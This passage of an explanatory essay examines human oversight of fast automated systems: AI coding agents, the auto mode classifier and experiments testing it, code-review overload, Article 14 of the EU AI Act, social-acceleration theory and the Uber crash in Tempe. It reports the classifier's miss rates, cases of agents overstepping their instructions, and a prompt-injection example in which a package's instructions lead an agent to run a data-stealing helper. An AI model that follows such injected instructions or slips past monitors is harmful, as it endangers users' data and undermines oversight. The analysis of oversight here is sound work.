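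At the end of 2026, countries were still discussing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November, after more than ten years of talks, the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an agreement. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reported that the group may also recommend whether to make the agreement legally binding.

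António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a proposal by seven countries to begin negotiating one failed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block whatever the experts propose in 2028.

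## Can people supervise AI agents that work faster than they can read?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending emails. It is slow compared with a Phalanx gun or a trading program. A single action often takes several seconds, long enough for an attentive person to press a stop button. Agents are hard to supervise mainly because they take so many actions, and because a person may have to read a lot to tell whether one is a mistake.

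### What an agent does between two instructions

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page. The model chooses an action, such as searching the code for the word "payment". Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. The agent might read six files, edit two, run the shop's tests, find that one fails, edit again and submit the change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle as one in which an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses other software to do them, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. The programmer types one sentence and may see no question or report until the work is finished.

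Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English. A large commercial model commonly writes 50 to 100 tokens a second, and some models on specialised chips write more than 1,000. At 75 tokens a second, a model writes about 300 characters every second, which take a person 7 to 11 seconds to read at the speeds Zheng and Meister give. Checking code takes longer than reading it, because the reviewer has to work out what the code will do. But an agent writes nothing while it waits for a test to finish, and much of what it writes needs no checking.

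If an agent acts every five seconds and its user needs a minute to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the agent, the agent takes 12 actions in that time. Ten agents running at once would take 120. Halving every agent's speed would reduce that to 60, but one person would still have ten separate processes to follow. The delay can also be far longer than a minute. In some incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, developers only worked out what their agents had done a week or more later.

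### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also let it approve its own actions, and could interrupt it at any time.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. If the agent wrote 75 tokens a second throughout, its user would need 5 to 8 minutes to read the output of a 45-second turn, and 5 to 8 hours for a 45-minute turn.

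People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching for moments when the agent needs correcting.

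This could well be better supervision. Someone who reads fifty harmless commands may have little attention left for the fifty-first, and a user who knows the agent's habits can tell when it is going wrong. However, the interruption rate can't establish that. Users who approve each action can object by refusing permission, but once they turn approvals off, they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if experienced users objected less often overall. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

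In 32 per cent of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which doesn't suggest that users were mainly looking for danger. A falling rate of intervention may also reflect that there is less to correct, rather than neglect. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

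A person has time to interrupt an agent that follows a mistaken approach for ten minutes, but has almost no chance of stopping a command that deletes a database in half a second. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. People had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where the work was harder to follow. These figures rely on Claude's classifications, which could not account for any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

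An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. It waits for the answer, so the user can take as long as he likes to think. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. But this protection depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on without asking.

### Who catches the dangerous command?

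In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with an automatic check, the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, go ahead. A second AI model, the classifier, checks the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

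In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) justified the change partly by reporting that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have found a whole plan easier to judge than a single command, or preferred a different approach.

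An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the request.

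| Who caught the dangerous command | Number of sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. If both had needed to approve every action, they would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the person would have added almost nothing. People's catch rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's did not fall.

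Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have paid less attention than programmers whose own files were at risk. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

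The experiment compares the classifier with people who click through requests, not with people who check carefully. The classifier missed 17 per cent of cases in an earlier test on 52 real instances of Claude overstepping its instructions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

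The programmer Simon Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approval requests. But in his post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic had hired another company, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude's newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the helper steals the user's data. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that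 could do serious harm, which protects the user even if nobody spots the attack.

The 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the classifier missed also matters more as agents do more. People missed about 86 per cent, roughly eight times as many. If users run eight times as many actions once the approval requests disappear, and the same share are dangerous, about as many dangerous commands will get through as before.

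### Twice as much code for each reviewer

A programmer who lets an agent run unattended can still ask a colleague to check the finished work. Software companies usually do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before merging. The change can wait until the reviewer has read it, so the reviewer doesn't have to respond within five seconds.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to code review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had roughly reached its goal, and AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull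 requests.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comments.

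People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 89. By the end there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The AI reviewers may have replaced the human ones adequately, the human reviews may never have caught much, or the damage may not have appeared yet. These measures miss faults that nobody has found, and people who look at less code will probably find fewer faults. They also don't show whether anyone still understands the code well enough to repair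 it in an emergency.

The study covers one company, which encouraged AI use and paid for as much as engineers wanted. It had no similar company without AI to compare the changes in reviewing against. Still, the company's shortage of reviewing time was partly its own choice, like the shortage that Amoroso and colleagues attribute to commanders who want more targets. The company could have trained more reviewers or merged fewer changes, but its target counted merged pull requests and did not measure how well they had been checked.

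### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Adding reviewers would help less if working with agents made people worse at reviewing, as Mitchell and colleagues argue it does. When an agent does the programming, its users get less practice at finding evidence and comparing solutions, and they know less about how the program works. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they usually work, but they fail in the unusual cases where oversight matters most.

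They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, later models may produce more of the same, which would give users even less reason to look closely.

The first part of the argument has some support. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who became distant from the code they had to review, and decades of research on automation, including the airline pilots whose thinking skills faded more than their flying skills. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline over one session, which may be temporary boredom or tiredness. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would need to test the same supervisors over months or years. Experienced users interrupt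 more often, which suggests that some people learn to supervise better, although it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs its user to authorise actions partway through a plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons to think adapting may be harder this time, but they do not show that it would be impossible.

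Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to test and protect supervisors' attention. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's work and give supervisors who miss them a break or more training. In its experiment, Anthropic in effect planted one error for each of 1,053 people. Supervisors could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Agents could present a complete piece of work for review instead of asking about every command. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors' attention is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge supervisors' performance.

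*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at fixed points, chosen by how risky and reversible the next action is, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. But if people approve nearly everything by habit, a long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough to need fewer of them.

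### An hour of review at 10,000 times the speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. One of his examples is a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a real one. If it kept working during an hour of human review, the reviewer would then have another 10,000 hours of its work to check, equal to nearly 14 months without a break.

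If the machine waits for review instead, the reviewer keeps as much control as before, but the wait takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a job takes a machine 100 hours and a person then spends one hour reviewing it. The table shows what happens as the machine gets faster and the review still takes an hour.

| Machine's speed | Time the machine works | Time the person reviews | Review as a share of the total |
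|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 hours | 1 hour | 1% |
| 10 times faster | 10 hours | 1 hour | 9% |
| 100 times faster | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 10,000 times faster | 36 seconds | 1 hour | 99% |

Skipping the review would save 1 per cent of the time at the original speed and 99 per cent at 10,000 times that speed, even though the review would be no harder and the work no safer. A company that competes on speed would therefore be under growing pressure to shorten or drop the review.

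Making a machine think faster doesn't speed up everything else. If the job includes a two-day laboratory test or a letter to a customer, the machine still has to wait, and a person can review its work in the meantime without delaying the job. Such waits can also give people time to prevent harm. A faster machine can decide to make a bank transfer sooner, but if the bank takes a day to complete it, the owner still has that day to cancel.

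### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

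- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Overseers can't prevent a harm while the system is running unless they have enough time, but the article gives no minimum for any of this.

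According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, these rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Many agents will fall outside them even then, because the classification depends on what a system is for, not how fast or independent it is. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but list no such classification for agents that write code. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't cover most uses of Claude Code.

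*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the human oversight requirement, where it applies, assumes too much about overseers' ability to understand what a system is doing in real time and to stop it or reverse its actions. Both are difficult when agents work at "superhuman speed and scale" and interact with one another. A switch that shuts an agent down after certain events works only if someone has specified those events beforehand, and restoring an earlier state can't undo an irreversible action. The paper also notes that companies that build high-risk systems must design oversight measures, but companies that use those systems have no clear duty to implement all of the measures.

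Their objection to shutdown switches is too broad if it covers every kind. A limit on total spending or deletions can stop an agent whatever the cause, much as a functioning capital limit could have stopped Knight's trading program. A manual stop button doesn't need a list of dangerous events either, although somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Their point about safe states is harder to answer. If an overseer stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, doctors may find some records in neither the old system nor the new one.

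*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers another reading of the article. It argues that if overseers can't respond effectively to an agent that is already running, the word "effectively" may oblige the company that builds the agent to support oversight before it acts as well. The paper leaves open who would be responsible for that oversight. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

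Suppose an agent screens 1,000 job applications in ten minutes. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each would need 50 hours to check them all, so she can't review each decision as the agent makes it. If the rejections go out a week later, she has time to check the doubtful cases and reverse the mistakes. If the agent emails each applicant immediately, she can still reverse a rejection, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job.

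## Does social acceleration take decisions away from politics?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply. AI agents came into wide use during those years, so legislators drafted much of the law without having seen one at work. Several social theorists think politics in general now has this problem. They argue that society changes faster while democratic decisions take as long as ever, so matters that parliaments used to settle are left to executives, markets and machines.

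Most of these theorists measured neither how fast society changes nor how many matters politicians decide. An older book offers terms that researchers could use to measure both.

### Deutsch's four quantities

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist born in Prague, borrowed from Wiener's cybernetics in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He noted that the word "government" comes from a Greek root for the art of the steersman, and he treated a government as a system pursuing a target that may move. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quoted his account at length as the basis for a proposed model of the US Congress. It uses four quantities:

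- Load is how far and how fast the target moves.
- Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and carrying out the response.
- Gain is the size of each correction.
- Lead is how far beyond the target's last known position the government can accurately predict it.

More load or lag makes success less likely, and more lead makes it more likely. More gain helps up to a point, after which the government overshoots, like the man in the shower. If the target moves at a steady rate and the government goes exactly where it aims, the relation is simple:

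gap = load × lag − lead

Suppose a city gains 1,000 households a year, and new homes appear four years after the count that prompted them. Without any forecast, the city will always be 4,000 homes short. If its planners correctly predict 3,000 of the 4,000 extra households, it will be 1,000 short. If growth then doubles while the forecast and the delay stay the same, the shortage rises to 5,000.

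Deutsch divided the lag into parts that researchers could time separately. Policymakers need time to notice a situation and to decide how to respond. Consultation adds a delay, orders take time to reach officials, and citizens take time to change their habits. A government can save months by skipping consultation, but it may lose them again if people who had no say are slower to comply.

In these terms, the claim that politics can no longer keep up means that load multiplied by lag has grown faster than lead. Faster technology can make it harder or easier for politics to keep up. Mobile banking increases a government's load if a rumour can empty a bank in an afternoon, but it reduces the lag if officials can see the withdrawals as they happen.

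Deutsch himself thought accelerating change was pushing people towards the limit of what their traditional intellectual equipment could handle. He recommended better equipment, including machines and more effective teamwork, rather than a slower society. Powell diagrammed the model and listed its parts but gave no numbers, so the paper doesn't show whether Congress was falling behind.

### Virilio's shrinking warning

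Paul Virilio's *Speed and Politics* (1977) is mainly about war. An army could once gain time by giving up ground, because the enemy had to cross it. Missiles cross any distance in minutes, so Virilio thought the contest was now over time instead of territory. He wrote that heads of state were getting less warning of a nuclear attack as a result. By his account, the superpowers had 15 minutes' warning in 1962, and Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the American warning to 30 seconds. By 1972 the normal warning was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for weapons in orbit.

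The 30 seconds cannot be a flight time to Washington. Washington is about 1,800 kilometres from Havana, so the missile would have to average 60 kilometres a second, nearly eight times the speed of a satellite in low orbit. At most, the figure could describe the time left after American radars detected the missile, and the United States could have lengthened that time by pointing better radars south. Virilio mostly discusses the speed of weapons, but warning time also depends on sensors.

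Virilio's political argument is stronger than his numbers. A missile defence must fire almost at once, so a leader who wanted one might have to let the lowest level of the system launch interceptors without asking. The superpowers largely gave up such defences in 1972, and Virilio read that year's arms agreements as an attempt to preserve "human" political power. He predicted that it would not last, because each side would keep improving its missiles until the warning time fell below a minute, and computer programs would then make the decision for war. He wrote that "the more speed increases, the faster freedom decreases", and concluded that disarming would first of all mean slowing down.

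Nearly fifty years later, the American president still decides whether to launch, according to public accounts. How long he has to decide depends partly on whether the country plans to launch on warning.

One of Virilio's examples suggests that speed can also help leaders. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes. Soviet officers watching their radar could have taken this for an attack on their own side. Washington explained the flight over the hot line, the direct link the two governments had set up after the Cuban crisis, and Moscow was reassured. Virilio compares President Johnson to a test pilot with a very narrow margin for manoeuvre. But the speed of the hot line gave Johnson some of that margin, since a letter carried by a diplomat would have arrived too late.

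### Rosa's three accelerations

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa applied the idea to ordinary life. Rosa, in *Social Acceleration*, which first appeared in German in 2005, distinguished three kinds:

- Technical acceleration makes transport, communication and production faster.
- The acceleration of social change makes knowledge, institutions and relationships go out of date sooner.
- The acceleration of the pace of life makes people do more in a day.

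Rosa points out in *What is Social Acceleration* that the formula for acceleration taught in school is no use for comparing sports records, computer models and changes of spouse, because these have no common unit. In all his examples, though, more happens per unit of time.

Rosa argues that faster tools leave people more hurried because people do so much more with them that they use up the time saved. Suppose someone used to write six letters a day at 20 minutes each, which took two hours. An email takes five minutes, but the same person now writes 40 a day, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. Critical-Theory's *Hartmut Rosa’s ‘Social Acceleration,’ Reviewed* describes a circle in which technical acceleration speeds up social change, social change speeds up daily life, and hurried people then want even faster tools.

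Rosa's argument about politics depends on what he calls the "shrinking of the present", where the present is the period during which past experience is still a reliable guide to what will happen. If that period shrinks, legislators have to revisit each question sooner and can predict less about it. In Deutsch's terms, the load rises while the lead falls. Rosa thinks the lag can't fall to match, because people with different values need time to hear one another and reach an agreement, and the fewer customs they share, the more time they need. Parliaments therefore can't keep up with the economy and technology they are supposed to govern. They start reacting to events instead of shaping them, and decisions move to faster institutions such as markets.

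Rosa concludes, as quoted in the review, that "politics has run out of time." He also describes a "frenetic standstill", in which constant change leaves everything essential the same because nobody is choosing a direction. The book is mostly diagnosis and gloomy prediction, with little about what to do.

Zantvoort, writing on the blog of the Journal of the History of Ideas, notes that Rosa traces many problems, including alienation, burnout, depression and failing political institutions, to the single phenomenon of social acceleration. A cause that explains so much is hard to test, because almost any bad news seems to confirm it. Van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research at Aarhus University, calls Rosa's theory rich and nuanced but says that it "lacks causal and empirical precision". He also criticises political scientists for focusing mostly on how people take part and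 how decisions get made, and too little on whether the resulting policies solve problems. A parliament could take longer over every law and still solve more problems if the laws were better.

### Scheuerman's fast executive

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman makes the narrower, more easily checked claim that acceleration shifts power from legislatures and courts to the executive, even if nobody amends the constitution. He argues that the designers of the separation of powers expected a single executive to act quickly in an emergency, and legislatures and courts to deliberate. The executive therefore gains power when more and more problems seem to need a quick answer. IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* uses his argument to explain government by decree, but accepts that a slow response to a pandemic would also be wrong.

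Scheuerman thinks constitutions change in a similar way. A formal amendment needs wide public support and may take years, so in a hurried society judges and officials adapt the constitution by reinterpreting it. He wants reformers to rethink the assumptions about time in the design of democratic institutions, but he doesn't conclude that society must slow down. He was still examining those assumptions twenty years later in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (Scheuerman, 2024).

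Congress's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits his theory only in part. The legislature acted quickly enough, as both houses voted within three days to let the president use force against whoever was responsible. But it had little time to deliberate, and it wrote the authorisation so broadly that successive presidents relied on it for the next two decades, in countries that hardly anyone had mentioned in the debate. The executive gained power because Congress gave away so much in those three days, and kept it because Congress didn't take it back later, when it had plenty of time.

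A fast executive does not necessarily upset the balance of power. Powell reports the scientist John Platt's argument that the framers of the US Constitution deliberately gave the parts of government different response times, so that it could react quickly without becoming unstable. This resembles supervisory control, with the legislature setting limits for a faster executive. The arrangement fails if the executive can ignore the limits or the legislature can't revise them before they go out of date.

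Legislatures can also speed up to match the executive. In *The Insecurity Of History*, Virilio discusses France's fast-track procedure for passing laws, and the National Assembly president's protest that good law needs time for reflection. When a government can hurry bills through parliament, the number of laws passed does not measure how much parliament decided.

### Stiegler and Land

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler was more concerned with thinking than with parliaments. In *Automatic Society*, published in French in 2015, he argued that computers process the traces people leave online so quickly that the results affect people before they have had time to reflect. For example, a video service can predict what a viewer will want next and start playing it before the viewer wants it. If enough people follow such suggestions, the predictions come true partly because the service made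 them. Stiegler borrowed Kant's distinction between understanding, the ability to sort experience under rules, and reason, the ability to consider what the rules are for. He thought people had automated understanding and were neglecting reason.

He argued for keeping the computers on, since automation frees people from routine jobs, and said society should pay them to use the time for study, shared projects and decisions that no calculation can make. Computation doesn't have to crowd out reflection, because whether people get to reflect depends on what an institution does between the calculation and the action. A tax office, for example, can calculate a bill in a millisecond and still give the taxpayer a month to dispute it.

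The British philosopher Nick Land (2017) made the bleakest of these predictions in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He observes that people assume they will always have as much time to deliberate as they once had. He thinks this time is undergoing "systematic compression", so that institutions become unable to decide anything and "events increasingly just happen."

Land explains this by feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which corrects any departure from a set temperature. Capitalism, in his view, uses positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other, so the process keeps growing for no purpose beyond growth. He calls people its "temporary host, not its master". Land writes that the only way forward is "further in", whereas most writers who diagnose a runaway process want to stop it. He dismisses attempts to keep the technology without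 the capitalism, because he thinks anything able to sustain the acceleration would be capital by definition.

Positive feedback does not by itself leave people without time to decide. The chemical reactor had positive feedback, and a slow operator could still control it if the error doubled slowly enough. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. By the same rule, which limits the delay to 1.44 doubling times, someone correcting it in proportion to its size could respond up to 34 years late. At 30 per cent a year, the limit would be just under four years. Institutions fit that equation loosely at best, but the comparison shows that both the growth rate and the time institutions take to respond matter. Land's essay estimates neither, so readers can't tell whether the time to decide will run out soon or last for generations.

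An essay in e-flux argues, against Land, that capitalism has stopped driving the change he relies on it to produce. The essay says that capitalism has produced ever more gadgets for individual consumers instead of the shocks he expected, and that anyone who wants a radically different society will have to bring it about by political means.

### Who is short of time?

William Connolly, an American political theorist, doubted that slower politics would be more democratic. In *Neuropolitics* (2002) he accepted that speed has dangers, but argued that a fast-moving society also exposes people to other ways of life and makes it harder for a majority to present its customs as natural. Groups that had no recognised place in the slower society can then demand one. He worried that people who long for a slower, more unified nation may blame minorities for its loss.

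Simon Glezos developed a similar view in *The Politics of Speed* (2012). He argued that the effects of speed depend on the institutions and movements that use it, and that fear of a fast and uncertain future can itself lead citizens to hand power to an executive. If he is right, beliefs about speed, rather than speed itself, cause some of the shift that Scheuerman describes.

Connolly and Glezos show that speed can widen political possibilities, which refutes the claim that it always narrows them, but they don't show how often speed widens them. If a government publishes a bill on Monday for a vote on Friday, opponents with phones can organise a protest by Wednesday, which they could hardly have done by post. Drafting a better bill in those two days would be harder than organising the protest.

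Sarah Sharma and Judy Wajcman criticised a different assumption, that machines speed up life for everyone. Sharma's *In the Meantime* (2014) compares people whose working days depend on one another, such as business travellers and the taxi drivers who wait for them. The traveller's day runs smoothly because the driver spends much of the night parked outside an airport. Neither person's life is simply faster, and the one with less power fits in with the other's timetable. Wajcman's *Pressed for Time* (2015) uses surveys of how people spend their days to question the idea that technology has reduced their leisure time. Average leisure time had changed much less than complaints about hurry suggest, and the pressure fell hardest on groups such as working parents, especially single mothers.

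A parliament's shortage of time can also result from a political choice. Suppose ministers publish a 400-page bill and allow two days for comments. At two minutes a page, a law firm with ten people could split the bill and read it in 80 minutes, while a volunteer reading alone after work would need more than 13 hours. The ministers, not technology, set the deadline, and they could extend it.

Virilio and Land treat the loss of time as something that happens to politicians, so they seldom consider that politicians can choose to slow things down. *Virilio, War, and Technology* points out that laws and rules also cause delay. Planning inquiries and merger waiting periods exist because legislatures decided that some things should take longer.

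### Fewer decisions, or earlier ones?

Even where the time for each decision has shrunk, politicians don't necessarily decide less. Suppose a legislature debates a rule on parking fines for 200 hours, and a computer then uses it to issue a million fines. That is 0.72 seconds of debate per fine, plus about a thousandth of a second of computing. The legislature still decided every fine, because it set the rule for all of them in advance.

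In *Speed and Politics*, Virilio quotes a remark that supports this objection. Andrew Stratton observed that automation does not abolish human error but transfers it "from the action stage to the conception stage". The same applies to human decisions, since someone chooses in advance what an automatic system will do, and often has years to choose. Virilio calls the remark brilliant, but goes on to describe a world in which decisions vanish. He is more persuasive when he argues that the early choices are passing to the engineers who design new weapons.

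Deciding earlier therefore keeps a matter political only if someone accountable to the public makes the decision. The table compares four American cases.

| Case | Time for the final step | Who decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in state pensions | None, because a formula sets it | Congress, in a law of 1972 |
| 15-minute halt in share trading | None, because a fall in prices triggers it | The exchanges, with the regulator's approval |
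| Response to a nuclear attack | Minutes | Military planners, who prepare the president's options largely in secret |
| Air strike under the 2001 authorisation | Minutes to months | Congress, in terms so broad that officials choose the target |

Before the 1972 law, Congress voted on each pension increase separately. It now makes fewer decisions about pensions but still controls them, so counting votes is a poor way to measure its control. Nobody needed the increases faster than Congress could vote on them. By contrast, Congress doesn't vote on the air strikes, even though officials may plan one for months and there is no shortage of time.

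The time spent on a decision is thus poor evidence of who controls it. Better evidence would be whether the early rule settles the outcome or merely names who will settle it, and whether legislators can change it when it stops working. Rosa's shrinking present matters more for changing rules than for making individual decisions. Suppose legislators need three years to turn the facts in front of them into a rule. The time for which the rule fits the facts is then

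useful life = time the facts hold − time needed to make the rule

If a rule takes three years to make and the facts behind it hold for 20, it is useful for 17 years. If the facts hold for five years, it is useful for two, and if they hold for only three, it is out of date on the day it takes effect. A legislature whose rules go out of date this quickly may pass as many laws as ever and still have little influence on what happens. This is the most plausible way in which acceleration could take decisions away from politics, and researchers could test it by measuring how long laws take to pass and how soon they need amending. The results would probably differ between policy areas such as pensions and software.

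Rules can also outlast their usefulness because nobody changes them. The pension formula of 1972 contained an error that made future benefits rise too fast when inflation was high, and Congress didn't correct it until 1977. In *When politics dams feedback*, a review of the economist Dan Davies's work on organisations, Levi describes how regulations accumulate until they entangle both the officials who apply them and the public. She thinks this may produce what Davies calls an "accountability sink", where nobody can answer for a decision because everybody was following a rule. Each rule may have been properly voted on, but the people it harms today find no one with the power to change the result.

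Deutsch defined a political system's capacity to learn as the resources it has not yet committed, compared with what it needs for a new challenge. If earlier laws commit 95 billion of a government's 100 billion budget and an epidemic will cost 10 billion, the government is 5 billion short, however quickly it decides. It must first borrow, raise taxes or repeal an earlier law. A government that handles speed by deciding more and more in advance will gradually lose the freedom it needs to respond to events it did not foresee.

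## Do added delays and stopping points restore oversight?

Rules made in advance work badly in unexpected situations, so designers sometimes make a machine pause and leave the final decision to a person. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, a fifth of a second after such a pause ended.

### One second in Tempe

A car was driving itself at night, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

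| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, discarding her earlier movements each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alarm | Looking down |
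| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second whenever it could avoid a collision only by braking very hard. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real, and the operator could take control. The company was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. Other vehicles had already run into the back of its test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB did not say why.

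The one-second pause didn't help the operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone and didn't know it had begun. When the alarm sounded, she had about as long as people need to press a button when they see a bull's eye. An earlier alarm would hardly have helped, since drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, but most of that time came before the software recognised an emergency.

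The one-second pause also left the software itself too little time to act. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began, and it was less than 4 metres away when the pause ended. To stop within 22 metres, it would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 metres per second squared. The brakes could reach about 9, but Uber had limited the software to 7. If the car had braked at 7 from the start of the pause, it would still have hit her, but at about 28 kilometres an hour instead of 63.

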